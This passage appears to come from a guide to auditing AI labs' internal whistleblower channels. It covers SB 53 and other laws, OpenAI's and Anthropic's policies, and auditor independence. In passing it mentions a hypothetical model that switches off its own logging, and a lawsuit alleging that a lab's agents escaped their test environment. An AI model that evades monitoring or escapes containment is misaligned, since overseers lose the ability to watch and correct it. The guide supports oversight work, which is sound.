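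"At least once each quarter" also allows a gap of almost six months, because a lab can share its cases with the directors on 1 January and not again until 30 June. A report that arrives on 2 January would then take 179 days to reach them, and the model in question may have been on sale for months by then. The monthly updates don't shorten this wait because they go to the reporter. A lab that relies on the quarterly papers to warn its board can therefore meet the requirement and still warn it too slowly.

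When a covered employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share does not apply "with respect to that officer or director", although it still applies to all the others. This exception does not expressly forbid telling the accused person. If the Larkfield engineer writes only that her finding deserves a second look, without alleging that the head of research did anything wrong, the exception may not apply, and he could receive her report in the ordinary way. An auditor should therefore check who had access to the case as well as who received the quarterly papers.

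### What makes a process reasonable

SB 53 does not define "reasonable". The word would add nothing if a process qualified just by being anonymous and including the monthly updates, the quarterly sharing and the exception for accused officers, because the act goes on to require those features anyway. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, gives a fuller reading, under which the channel should be accessible, confidential and monitored by trained staff. The act supports a generous interpretation because it directs courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes.

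LawAI criticises the act for leaving so much about the internal channel open. A company could put the channel under its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report. Either choice could deter people from using the channel. The act sets no confidentiality policy and does not explicitly bar the company from trying to identify anonymous reporters. Reporters are also easier to identify if the lab admits only covered employees to the channel. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still counted the internal channel and the posting of employees' rights as improvements.

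Until a court or regulator settles what counts as a reasonable process, an auditor can report breaches of explicit requirements separately from weaknesses that could make the process unreasonable. A missing monthly update is a breach. A channel run by an executive who may be accused in a report is a weakness, and the auditor should explain which reading of "reasonable" that judgement depends on. If the two kinds of finding are mixed, management could dismiss a clear breach as a matter of opinion.

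The explicit duties translate into criteria as follows:

| Duty under section 1107.1 | Evidence of compliance | Evidence of breach |
|---|---|---|
| No rule or contract blocks protected disclosures (a, b) | Employment, severance and equity agreements that expressly permit them | A clause requiring permission to contact the Attorney General; a warning letter that relies on such a clause |
| No retaliation for a protected disclosure (a) | Reasons for a dismissal or demotion that the company recorded before the disclosure and applied to others | Criticism of the employee that begins only after the disclosure, with no independent reason for it |
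| Clear notice of rights (d) | Workplace notices plus records for new and remote staff, or annual acknowledgements from everyone on the list of covered employees | Remote staff who have received nothing, where the lab relies on posters; missing acknowledgements, where it relies on annual notices |
| Anonymous process, open to good-faith concerns (e)(1) | A working form that needs no name or company login; accepted reports that rest on sincere belief | A mandatory login that identifies the sender; cases rejected at intake for lack of proof |
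| Monthly update to the reporter (e)(1) | Dated messages no more than a month apart, giving the status and any action taken | A longer gap in an open case; messages that leave out action the lab has taken |
| Quarterly sharing with officers and directors (e)(2)(A) | Papers containing each disclosure and response, with proof of delivery | A case missing from the papers; a one-line summary in place of the disclosure |
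| Exception for an accused officer or director (e)(2)(B) | Distribution lists that omit the accused and include the others | A case withheld from all directors because it accuses one of them |

If the accused person had access to the case file, that would be strong evidence that the process was unreasonable, even though it would not breach the wording of the exception.

### Enforcement so far

California's first major lawsuit over a frontier lab's safety practices does not appear to be based on these duties. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026 and sued it on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The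 complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified.

The allegations are unproven, but they matter for any audit of OpenAI's channel. Speak-up cases raised before the attack about the test environment could become evidence, so the auditor would have to make sure nobody deletes or alters them. Bonta's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, which gives employees a way to report outside the channel.

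No official statistics exist yet. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It will not include concerns raised only inside a company, so an auditor cannot use it to tell whether a lab receives unusually few internal reports.

Penalties for breaching the speak-up duties are small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, but the section on fines does not mention section 1107.1. LawAI puts the state penalty for violating whistleblower protections at up to $10,000 per violation, although an employee can also sue for damages and ask a court for an injunction. A lab that describes its channel in its published framework could face the larger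 fines if it doesn't run the channel as described, because that may count as failing to follow the framework.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This makes the internal channel more important, because it may be the only place where a broken safety commitment comes to light.

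### European deadlines

A lab with staff in the European Union must meet different deadlines. Directive 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower law, requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act.

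A lab can meet one law's timetable and still miss the other's. If an employee reports on 1 June, the directive requires an acknowledgement by 8 June. If the company sends it on 8 June, feedback is due by 8 September. SB 53 sets no deadline for an acknowledgement but requires monthly updates. A lab that wants one procedure for both laws should acknowledge a report within seven days and then update the reporter every month. The directive also protects contractors and former staff, whom section 1107.1 leaves out. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the auditor needs to check the law of the country where the reporter works, particularly on whether the company must accept anonymous reports.

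The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, adds a smaller criterion. According to METR, signatories commit to telling their workers every year about their whistleblower protection policy. A poster in the office would satisfy California's rule for people who work there, but would not by itself show that the company had kept this commitment.

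### Complaint procedures at listed companies

US stock exchange rules, based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, require the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must have a confidential, anonymous way to submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. The rules apply to Google DeepMind through its listed parent, Alphabet. They apply to Anthropic or OpenAI only once that company's own shares are listed, so an auditor has to check whether they were listed during the period under review.

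A stock exchange listing gives an employee a route to a board committee, but these rules don't require the committee to hear concerns that a model is dangerous. Boeing was a listed company, and its Audit Committee had no mandate for aircraft safety. The auditor should check whether a safety concern sent to the address for accounting complaints reaches the directors responsible for safety, or whether someone closes it as outside the committee's remit.

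### Illinois and New York

Two more state laws on frontier AI take effect on 1 January 2027. METR explains that one of them, Illinois SB 315, repeats California's bans on gagging and retaliation and adds the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency as recipients of protected disclosures. It also amends the general Illinois whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the act. The amendment doesn't name a recipient, so METR thinks it may cover disclosure to the press. A confidentiality policy that complies with California law could therefore violate Illinois law.

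From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed its framework and published the required reports, and will assess its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test the speak-up channel specifically, so a lab should not treat a clean Illinois audit as evidence that its channel works.

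New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, particularly after an amendment signed in March 2026 that, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, aligned the two. However, the San Francisco Public Press reports that New York relies on its existing law for whistleblowers. That law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and that significant harm to even one person is enough. If two engineers at the same lab, one in California and one in New York, reported a danger that threatened 20 people, the one in New York might be the only one protected.

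The new Illinois and New York laws will also give developers less time to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally 72 hours. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company may discover an incident through an anonymous report. If the hotline receives the report on a Friday evening and a compliance officer first reads it on Tuesday morning, the 72 hours have already passed. A lab could argue that it discovered the incident only when someone competent read the report, but relying on that argument would be unwise. The auditor should measure how long a report takes, from receipt, to reach the person who decides whether to notify the state.

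### Federal law

SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so an auditor has to check that it still applies on the dates under review. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended a national framework to Congress. KPMG, in its alert *State AI Safety Laws*, called it unclear whether the administration would challenge the California, New York or Illinois acts under the order. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute. Unless Congress overrides SB 53 or a court blocks it, a lab that stops sending monthly updates because it expects federal law to prevail is in breach.

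The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. A lab that does classified work might use this exception to withhold a disclosure from directors who lack security clearance. The auditor should ask to see the contract term, because a general reference to national security would not establish a conflict.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees. It would also cover reports of dangers below California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. METR's comparison of frontier AI laws, updated in July 2026, includes no federal statute. Unless Congress has passed the bill by the time of the audit, an auditor can recommend its standards to a lab but cannot report a failure to meet them as a breach of law.

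## Set the company criteria: what AI labs' own policies promise

A lab's policies can promise more than the law requires, for example by opening the channel to contractors or to dangers too small to kill 50 people. To use a policy as an audit criterion, the auditor breaks it into separate promises and notes who has to do what, by when, and which record would show it. The policy's verbs determine what counts as a breach. If a company writes that it "will" notify the board, failing to do so is a breach. If it "aims" to reply within two days, one late reply is only a missed target, but twenty in a row suggest that nobody was trying to meet it. If it "may" tell a committee, staying silent is not a breach, and the auditor can only ask how staff decide.

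OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. When Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* appeared, Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish one. Both companies have since revised their policies.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company, a much broader group than the "covered employees" of SB 53. An AI safety concern can be about any risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, with no minimum number of deaths. The policy mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union.

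For a report of misconduct, OpenAI describes these steps:

1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, usually in Compliance, Employee Relations or Security.
3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
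5. The reporter receives an update within 30 days of the initial report, unless there are extenuating circumstances.
6. In some kinds of case, including harassment and retaliation, the company may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closure to ask about support and retaliation.

None of these deadlines applies to AI safety concerns. Compliance reviews these concerns with subject matter experts to check whether the right decision-makers are acting, or have acted, on sufficient information. It may conclude that a concern is about a business or policy decision in which the appropriate people are already involved. It may also escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on risks from OpenAI's models) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". Compliance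 tells an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for that.

Suppose the engineer whose model switches off its logging uses the Integrity Line on Monday 2 March. If she reports that a colleague deliberately removed her finding from a test report, she can expect an acknowledgement by Wednesday and an update by 1 April. If she reports only that the model is dangerous, the policy sets no deadline for an acknowledgement or an update.

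She would also lose the conflict check, which OpenAI describes only for misconduct reports. This is a serious omission in the written policy. At Larkfield, the invented lab, a conflict check might have kept the engineer's report away from the head of research.

The boundary between the tracks is also hard to apply. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing and limiting dangerous capabilities, as an AI safety concern. It lists intentional violations of AI safety policies, and any violation of AI safety law, as misconduct. A report that a team skipped a required test therefore belongs on the safety track if the team did so by mistake and on the misconduct track if it did so on purpose, but the person reporting it will seldom know which. And if OpenAI relies on the framework to comply with SB 53, even an accidental departure from it may break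 the law and so count as misconduct.

The auditor can pull every case that mentions the Preparedness Framework and check which track it took, who chose the track, and when. Reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act need the same check. OpenAI's European appendix adds no deadline for acknowledging reports, but the EU directive's seven-day limit still applies to any report the directive covers, however Compliance classifies it.

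### OpenAI's reason for treating safety differently

OpenAI says that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary research, product and launch discussions, because evaluating them can require a lot of context. It adds that people can disagree about them in good faith. This reasoning has some merit. An investigator can compare receipts to establish whether someone forged an expense claim, but several specialists may need a week of experiments to determine whether a model's behaviour is dangerous or an artefact of the test. Treating the colleague who first called it an artefact as a suspect would probably make the discussion worse.

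But this is a reason to involve experts, and it doesn't explain the missing deadlines. Compliance staff don't need technical context to acknowledge a report within two days or to ask whether the proposed expert approved the launch. A lab also couldn't easily avoid SB 53's requirement for monthly updates by calling the investigation a review.

OpenAI's standard for the review is useful to an auditor, who can test whether the right people decided on sufficient information without judging whether the model is safe. In the engineer's case, the auditor would find out who had authority over the release, obtain the papers those people read before approving it, and compare the papers with her report. If those people read that monitoring had worked throughout, they lacked her finding, and Compliance was wrong to conclude that they had decided on sufficient information. If the papers described the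 finding and gave reasons for discounting it, Compliance could reasonably close the case, even if the engineer still disagreed.

OpenAI's policy could also discourage people from reporting. It asks staff to raise safety concerns that discussion and collaboration are not resolving. It also asks anyone who disagrees with a decision to reflect on whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. Another passage lets people escalate a concern "at any time". These passages are compatible, but a busy case handler might cite the first to send back a report because the reporter had not yet discussed the concern with her team. SB 53 sets no such condition, so rejected and withdrawn cases deserve a close reading.

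OpenAI also defines good faith as a reasonable belief, which is stricter than SB 53's test for using the anonymous process. The definition appears in the part of the policy that covers retaliation, so it is a problem only if intake staff use it to decide which reports to accept.

### Recipients and outside disclosure at OpenAI

Transformer criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for running its reporting channels through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In the current version, Compliance manages the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and communicates the outcome. But much of the original conflict of interest remains if the head of Compliance reports to the general counsel.

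OpenAI also expects managers to escalate issues promptly through the appropriate pathways. An auditor can use this as a criterion when checking for the gap in managers' records that the FAA's panel found at Boeing. But the policy doesn't require managers to record concerns they believe are resolved, so some concerns raised with them may go unrecorded.

The company says it cannot access the metadata of an anonymous Integrity Line report to determine who sent it. This claim is unusually checkable because a specialist can test it against the system's settings and the contract with any outside provider. The company makes no comparable promise in the policy that nobody will try to identify the sender from the report's content.

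OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to government bodies, including Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, without telling the company first. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, and OpenAI says separately that confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy therefore lacks the general route to an independent safety organisation that the Right to Warn letter asked for.

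The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 partly concerns this boundary. They wrote in an open letter that they had acted within the working norms of the time and had communicated with outside parties in coordination with board members and executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports. Both accounts could be partly right if everyday practice had drifted away from the written rules. An auditor therefore needs the approvals and exceptions that applied on the relevant date as well as the policy,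 because the policy alone may not show what staff were allowed to do.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its scaling policy

Anthropic's published reporting policy is narrower, covering suspected noncompliance with the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for implementing the RSP.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), dated July 2026, lets staff report anonymously or by name and says at least one available recipient must be an executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member. The separate reporting policy provides only for another senior leader in that case. The auditor can check whether the web form follows the RSP's stronger promise.

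The default matters because the RSO also makes the decisions that people are likely to complain about. The chief executive and the RSO give final approval to Anthropic's Risk Reports, the published assessments of its models' dangers, and to the development or deployment plans that depend on them. By default, an employee who thinks a Risk Report understates a danger would be writing to someone who approved it. If she describes the error without accusing anyone, the company might not treat her report as one about the RSO's conduct, in which case no board member would have to receive it.

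The RSP also does not say that the board member has to be independent of management. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister and sits on one of the board's committees, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the company's IPO filing of October 2026. Sending her the report would satisfy the RSP's wording. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Either would be a more convincing recipient for a complaint about an executive, but the RSP's reporting clause does not mention the committee.

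A February 2026 revision of the reporting policy let employees inquire informally about a possible violation, but an informal conversation does not count as a report. This is sensible because someone who is unsure what the RSP requires can ask without starting an investigation. But she may leave reassured, believing she has reported the problem, when the company has no duty to investigate it, document it or include it in the board's quarterly update. The auditor should ask whether anyone keeps notes of these inquiries and, if so, use them to check whether staff who described a likely breach learned how to file a report.

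Anthropic also commits to testing its hotline periodically. The useful records are each test's date, result and route. A test that goes only to the RSO would not show whether reports can reach the alternative recipient.

### What counts as noncompliance

The scope of Anthropic's channel changes whenever the RSP changes. In 2024 the company maintained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026, and now commits to delay in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors, and sets many of its other aims in a roadmap that it may revise. A report of inadequate safeguards that might have described a breach in January 2026 might have described only a missed goal in March, and a case handler could then close it as outside the channel's scope without anyone assessing the danger.

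A second ambiguity concerns the safeguards that Anthropic describes in its Risk Reports. The company promises either to keep its practices consistent with these descriptions or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Suppose a Risk Report states that staff log all internal use of a model, and a team turns the logging off for a month. This does not necessarily breach the RSP if the company records and discloses it. But the company can only record deviations it knows about, so it may need an employee's report to comply. A handler who dismisses that report because deviations are allowed would be misreading the policy.

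### When Anthropic's board hears

In its RSP, Anthropic promises the board quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, whether substantiated or not. This improves on Boeing's chart of substantiated cases. But Anthropic promises the board prompt notice only if it determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

Both conditions take time to establish. Suppose an employee reports on 5 April that a dangerous-capability test was faulty, the company releases the model on 15 May, and the investigation confirms the fault on 4 June. Prompt notice would then reach the board 20 days after the release. A quarterly update might arrive earlier or later. Anthropic promises to investigate "promptly" but sets no deadline, and the RSP does not require it to hold a release while a report is open. It could tell the directors sooner. For each serious case, the auditor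 can measure the time from receipt of the report to the first message to a director, and compare the date of that message with the release date.

Anthropic also promises a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept the RSP's main procedural commitments. For example, the reviewer might check that the quarterly updates went out. The review is designed to focus on procedure rather than substantive outcomes, so a clean result would not show that an investigator reached a sound conclusion about a faulty test.

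One change in version 3.4 affects who can raise a concern. Until July, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of that group sees a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites security, which is a plausible reason for a growing workforce. But fewer people can now notice if the public version omits something important, and anyone who anonymously reports a concern about a redacted passage is easier to identify.

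### The broader policy and the second framework

AIWI pointed out that the version published in December 2025 was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handled violations of law and misconduct unrelated to the RSP under other policies, which it had not published. AIWI also noted that the company had written the policy for employees and board members but seemed to let research partners and organisations that evaluate models use the channel. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside provider. According to Anthropic (2026), the February revision expanded the reporting channels, added the informal inquiries and brought the policy into line with the rewritten RSP.

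The unpublished policies matter for SB 53. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists three main channels for AI safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for potential violations of the RSP. But Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53. That framework covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which are not among the RSP's thresholds.

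An Anthropic employee who discovers that colleagues skipped a cyber test required by the compliance framework may have found a violation of SB 53, for which the law requires an anonymous reporting route. Yet the only channel the hub describes as anonymous is for breaches of the RSP. One of the unpublished policies may well give her a route, or the NAVEX form may accept her report. The auditor can find out by reading those policies and following a cyber case from the form to its recipient.

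### Finding the version in force

In July 2026, OpenAI's website still presented the January policy as current. Anthropic's revised policy took effect inside the company in February, but Anthropic didn't post it publicly until 24 March, so for several weeks outsiders were reading rules that its staff no longer used. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* itself went through four more versions between April and July, though the clause on noncompliance reports kept its wording from version 3.0.

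Case handlers should apply the version of the policy in force when the events took place. For promises about how the company handles reports, they should apply the version in force when they received the report. An auditor who applies today's policy to last winter's cases may report breaches of promises the company had not yet made, and miss breaches of promises it has since dropped.

### Other labs and the transparency ratings

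Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose much less. None of them had published a whistleblowing policy by summer 2025, according to wallstreet-online's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*. At the end of that year, Transformer counted only two companies that had, and these three and Microsoft were not among them. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft must have accounting complaint procedures because they are listed companies, but an outsider can learn little from those procedures about how they handle warnings about a model. An internal auditor at any of these companies can ask for the full internal policy, but someone judging an audit from outside has to rely mainly on the legal criteria.

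Two organisations assess the companies' transparency. AIWI does so as part of a campaign it leads, which more than 30 organisations and experts backed at its launch. The campaign asks companies first to publish their policies and then to provide evidence of how well the systems work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In 2025 the institute considered whether a company had published its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy was, and how the company had treated people who spoke up.

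These assessments depend largely on what outsiders can see, so a company can earn credit for a published policy that its staff ignore or lose marks for keeping a well-run system private. A high mark for transparency is therefore weak evidence that a serious concern would reach a decision-maker. Publication still has some value because employees can compare the promises before they need them and critics can point out gaps, as AIWI did with Anthropic's policy.

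The ratings also go out of date quickly. The campaign's original list named Anthropic among the companies that had published nothing, which stopped being true in December 2025. Any rating of OpenAI or Anthropic based on evidence from 2025 applies to a policy that has since been replaced, even if the rating appeared later. Auditors who cite one should give the date of its evidence and check each company's website again.

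### The published promises compared

A company may do things in practice that its public policy doesn't promise, so the gaps in the last row need checking against internal procedures and case files. They are breaches only if the lab has failed to do what SB 53 requires.

| | OpenAI, policy of January 2026 | Anthropic, reporting policy of February 2026 and RSP version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected noncompliance with the RSP; unpublished policies cover other matters |
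| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others providing services; more groups in the EU | Employees and board members; on AIWI's reading of the 2025 version, apparently also research partners and evaluators |
| Recipient | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line; further options for misconduct | The RSO by default; an executive who does not report to the RSO as an alternative; a board member if the report concerns the RSO |
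| Deadlines | Misconduct: acknowledgement within 2 business days (a target) and an update within 30 days. AI safety: none | A "prompt" investigation, with no number of days in the RSP |
| Route to the board | Safety concerns may go to the Safety and Security Committee, and serious misconduct allegations to the Audit Committee | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk |
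| Gaps against SB 53 | No promise of monthly updates on safety concerns, or of quarterly sharing with officers and directors | No promise of monthly updates in the RSP; quarterly updates that need not contain the disclosures themselves or go to officers; an anonymous channel described as covering only the RSP |

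## Plan the audit: independence, access to confidential files and reporting line

An audit loses most of its value if the auditors helped to run the channel, and many companies have this problem. According to ACFE and the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, internal audit managed or oversaw 42% of hotline programmes, alone or with other departments. Only 39% of the programmes underwent formal audits.

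The 42% figure is weak evidence about AI labs. ACFE, an association of fraud examiners, and the Institute of Internal Auditors surveyed their own members worldwide in December 2022 and January 2023, and received 1,600 responses. The figure covers the three-quarters of respondents whose organisations had a hotline. Half of that group were internal auditors, so the survey probably overstates how often internal audit is involved. Only 2% worked in the information industry.

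The survey question also combined managing a hotline with overseeing it, and overseeing might mean only reading quarterly statistics. The Chartered IIA's *Whistleblowing and corporate governance*, a briefing last reviewed in February 2014, reports more specifically that 41% of the heads of internal audit it surveyed had day-to-day responsibility for their organisation's whistleblowing arrangements.

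### Who can give independent assurance

The Chartered IIA's *Internal audit and whistleblowing* takes the position that internal auditors who triage or investigate reports cannot also give the board assurance about the channel. Steve Giles agrees in an article for ACCA, an international accountancy body. He adds that companies involve internal auditors because staff may trust a channel more if people independent of management take part in it. That may well be true, but the board then has to get its assurance from someone else.

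The Chartered IIA says internal auditors who don't handle reports should still have the right to hear of every one, so that they can consider what it means for the company's controls. A reviewer can find out whether internal audit also handles reports by checking whether an internal auditor triaged, assigned, investigated or closed any case.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) set more detailed rules, which also bind outside firms that provide internal audit services:

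- Auditors must not assess activities for which they were previously responsible. If they had that responsibility within the past 12 months, the Standards presume that they are not objective.
- If the head of internal audit is responsible for a function, someone outside internal audit must oversee any audit of it.
- If the head has a lasting role beyond auditing, the company must find another source of assurance for that area, such as an outside provider who reports independently to the board.
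- If the role is temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance while it lasts and for 12 months afterwards.

Auditors can also have a conflict of interest when none of them has worked on a case. The Standards warn against internal auditors testing an activity run by the executive to whom the head of internal audit reports administratively. If a lab's general counsel approves the internal audit budget and supervises the compliance team that runs the hotline, auditors who test the hotline are testing the work of an executive who can cut their funding. The preferred arrangement in the Standards is for the head to report administratively to the chief executive, which removes this conflict but creates another when a case concerns the chief executive.

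The Standards list investments among the ties that may compromise an auditor. An auditor with equity in a lab could lose money if a safety report delays a launch. The board can require auditors to disclose their holdings, and it can ask an outsider to check their conclusions on cases that affected a release.

### Three ways to resolve the conflict

Suppose the internal audit team at Larkfield, the invented lab, has triaged hotline reports for two years, and Larkfield moves the hotline to compliance on 1 March 2027. Until 1 March 2028, the Standards would presume that the auditors who had triaged reports were not objective about the hotline. Even after that date, they should not assess cases they had triaged themselves.

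The new owner may not be independent either. A Canadian fraud examiner told ACFE and the Institute of Internal Auditors that a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive often decides whether a complaint has merit, so the board may never hear of it. Larkfield could instead give the hotline to an outside provider. In the survey, 54% of respondents rated their hotline very or extremely effective where outsiders ran all of it, compared with 39% where only internal staff ran it. But many respondents helped run or oversee the programmes they rated. Someone inside the company would also still have to act on the reports the provider passes on.

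A second option is to hire an outside reviewer, which is the quickest way to get an independent audit if a board committee chooses the firm, agrees the fee and receives the report directly. If the general counsel does this instead, the reviewer depends on an executive whose department may have handled the cases. The firm should not have designed the channel, and it should not rely on the lab for much of its other income. Its staff will need time to learn how the lab tests and releases models.

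Larkfield could also have another body, such as a parent company's audit team, audit the triage while Larkfield's own auditors test the rest. This may be cheaper, but the parts are hard to separate. If an internal auditor wrongly labelled a safety warning as a personal grievance, colleagues who tested the investigation would be judging the consequences of that mistake. And if the head of internal audit was responsible for the hotline, someone outside the department would have to oversee the internal auditors' work anyway.

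Larkfield would do best to hire an outside reviewer for the next audit and move the hotline at the same time. Its internal auditors could take over the testing a year later, starting with cases they had not handled. Whoever does the audit also needs a technical specialist who had no part in the decisions under review.

### Whether existing audits cover the channel

A lab may already have an outside audit that doesn't cover its speak-up channel. The Illinois audits due from 2028 need not test the channel, although an auditor could reasonably count it among the internal controls. California's AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors, and a register can help a board find one, but a company could hire a registered firm and still leave the channel out of the contract.

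The same caution applies to any audit under the White House accord on self-policing by AI companies. In each case, the board should read the engagement letter, the contract that sets out what the auditor will examine, and ask how many speak-up cases the auditor read. If the auditor read none, the audit provides no direct evidence about how the company handles reports.

Anthropic's yearly third-party review comes closer to auditing the speak-up channel, but a reviewer would not need to open a case file to confirm that the board received its quarterly updates.

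OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies identify some of the people who run their channels, but don't show whether the companies' internal auditors are independent of those channels. The auditors could be independent if they take no part in individual cases. To check, a director could ask for the internal audit charter, the list of case assignments and the head of internal audit's latest confirmation of independence, which the Standards require at least once a year.

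### Access without exposing reporters

The Institute of Internal Auditors expects internal auditors to have unrestricted access to the records and people they need. But each additional person who reads a report makes it more likely that someone will recognise an anonymous reporter. One American internal auditor told ACFE and the Institute that management sometimes responds to a complaint by asking who filed it, and the audit must not help anyone find out.

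Giving each person a code and using it in every document is better than blacking out every name, which would protect the reporter but also hide conflicts of interest. At Larkfield, the redacted file might show that R1 reported the logging problem and E7 assessed the report. The committee's minutes would show that E7 had already dismissed the finding, and the launch plan would show that E7 was responsible for the release date. The auditor could see the conflict without learning who R1 was.

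Compliance should not redact the files, because it could remove evidence of its own mistakes. The hotline provider, or a lawyer working for a board committee, can redact them and keep the key to the codes. The auditor can then choose a few redacted passages and ask whoever redacted them to confirm, without revealing the text, that they contain only identifying details. The auditor also needs the list of case numbers directly from the provider, because it can't tell from the redacted files alone whether any are missing.

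Before the audit starts, the board committee should approve a short list of named people who may read the files. Their access should be read-only and end with the audit, and someone outside the audit team should check the access logs during the audit. Each should agree in writing not to try to identify a reporter, whether by comparing writing styles, checking login records or asking colleagues. They can send questions for an anonymous reporter through the case mailbox.

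In the EU, Directive 2019/1937 forbids a company from disclosing a reporter's identity to anyone beyond the authorised staff who receive or follow up reports, unless the reporter explicitly consents or a narrow legal exception applies. A lab should not assume that its auditors count as authorised staff. The audit report can also reveal who raised a concern, so it should not name a small team that a single report came from.

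### Legally privileged investigations

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. The company may lose this protection by sharing them with outsiders, so a general counsel can have good reason to withhold an interview memo from outside auditors, particularly during a lawsuit. But General Motors' lawyers had seen claims about its ignition switch for years before the recall, and an audit that excluded everything lawyers had handled would miss that kind of failure.

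The Institute of Internal Auditors advises heads of internal audit to consult lawyers about privilege. The lab and the auditor can agree on a procedure before any dispute arises:

1. The legal department lists every speak-up case in which it claims privilege, with the date, the general subject and the reason.
2. The auditor receives the records that are not privileged. These would normally include the original report, the date of receipt, the messages to the reporter and the release decision.
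3. A lawyer who works for the board committee, and had no part in the case, reads the withheld documents. The lawyer answers a fixed set of factual questions, such as whether a technical expert assessed the concern and when a decision-maker received it.
4. The committee settles any disagreement within a fixed number of days.

The committee's lawyer should first check that answering these questions would not put the privilege at risk. The list from the first step can also show whether the legal department claims privilege more often over safety cases than over others. If it claims privilege over two of 30 expense cases but nine of ten safety cases, the auditor should report the difference and ask for an explanation.

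### When the company refuses access

The Standards call a restriction on access a scope limitation. The auditor must first try to resolve the limitation with management, and if that fails, the head of internal audit must take it to the board. Management can also obstruct an audit by responding slowly to requests for information, which the Standards give as an example of interference. The plan should therefore set a date after which the auditor will treat an unanswered request as a refusal.

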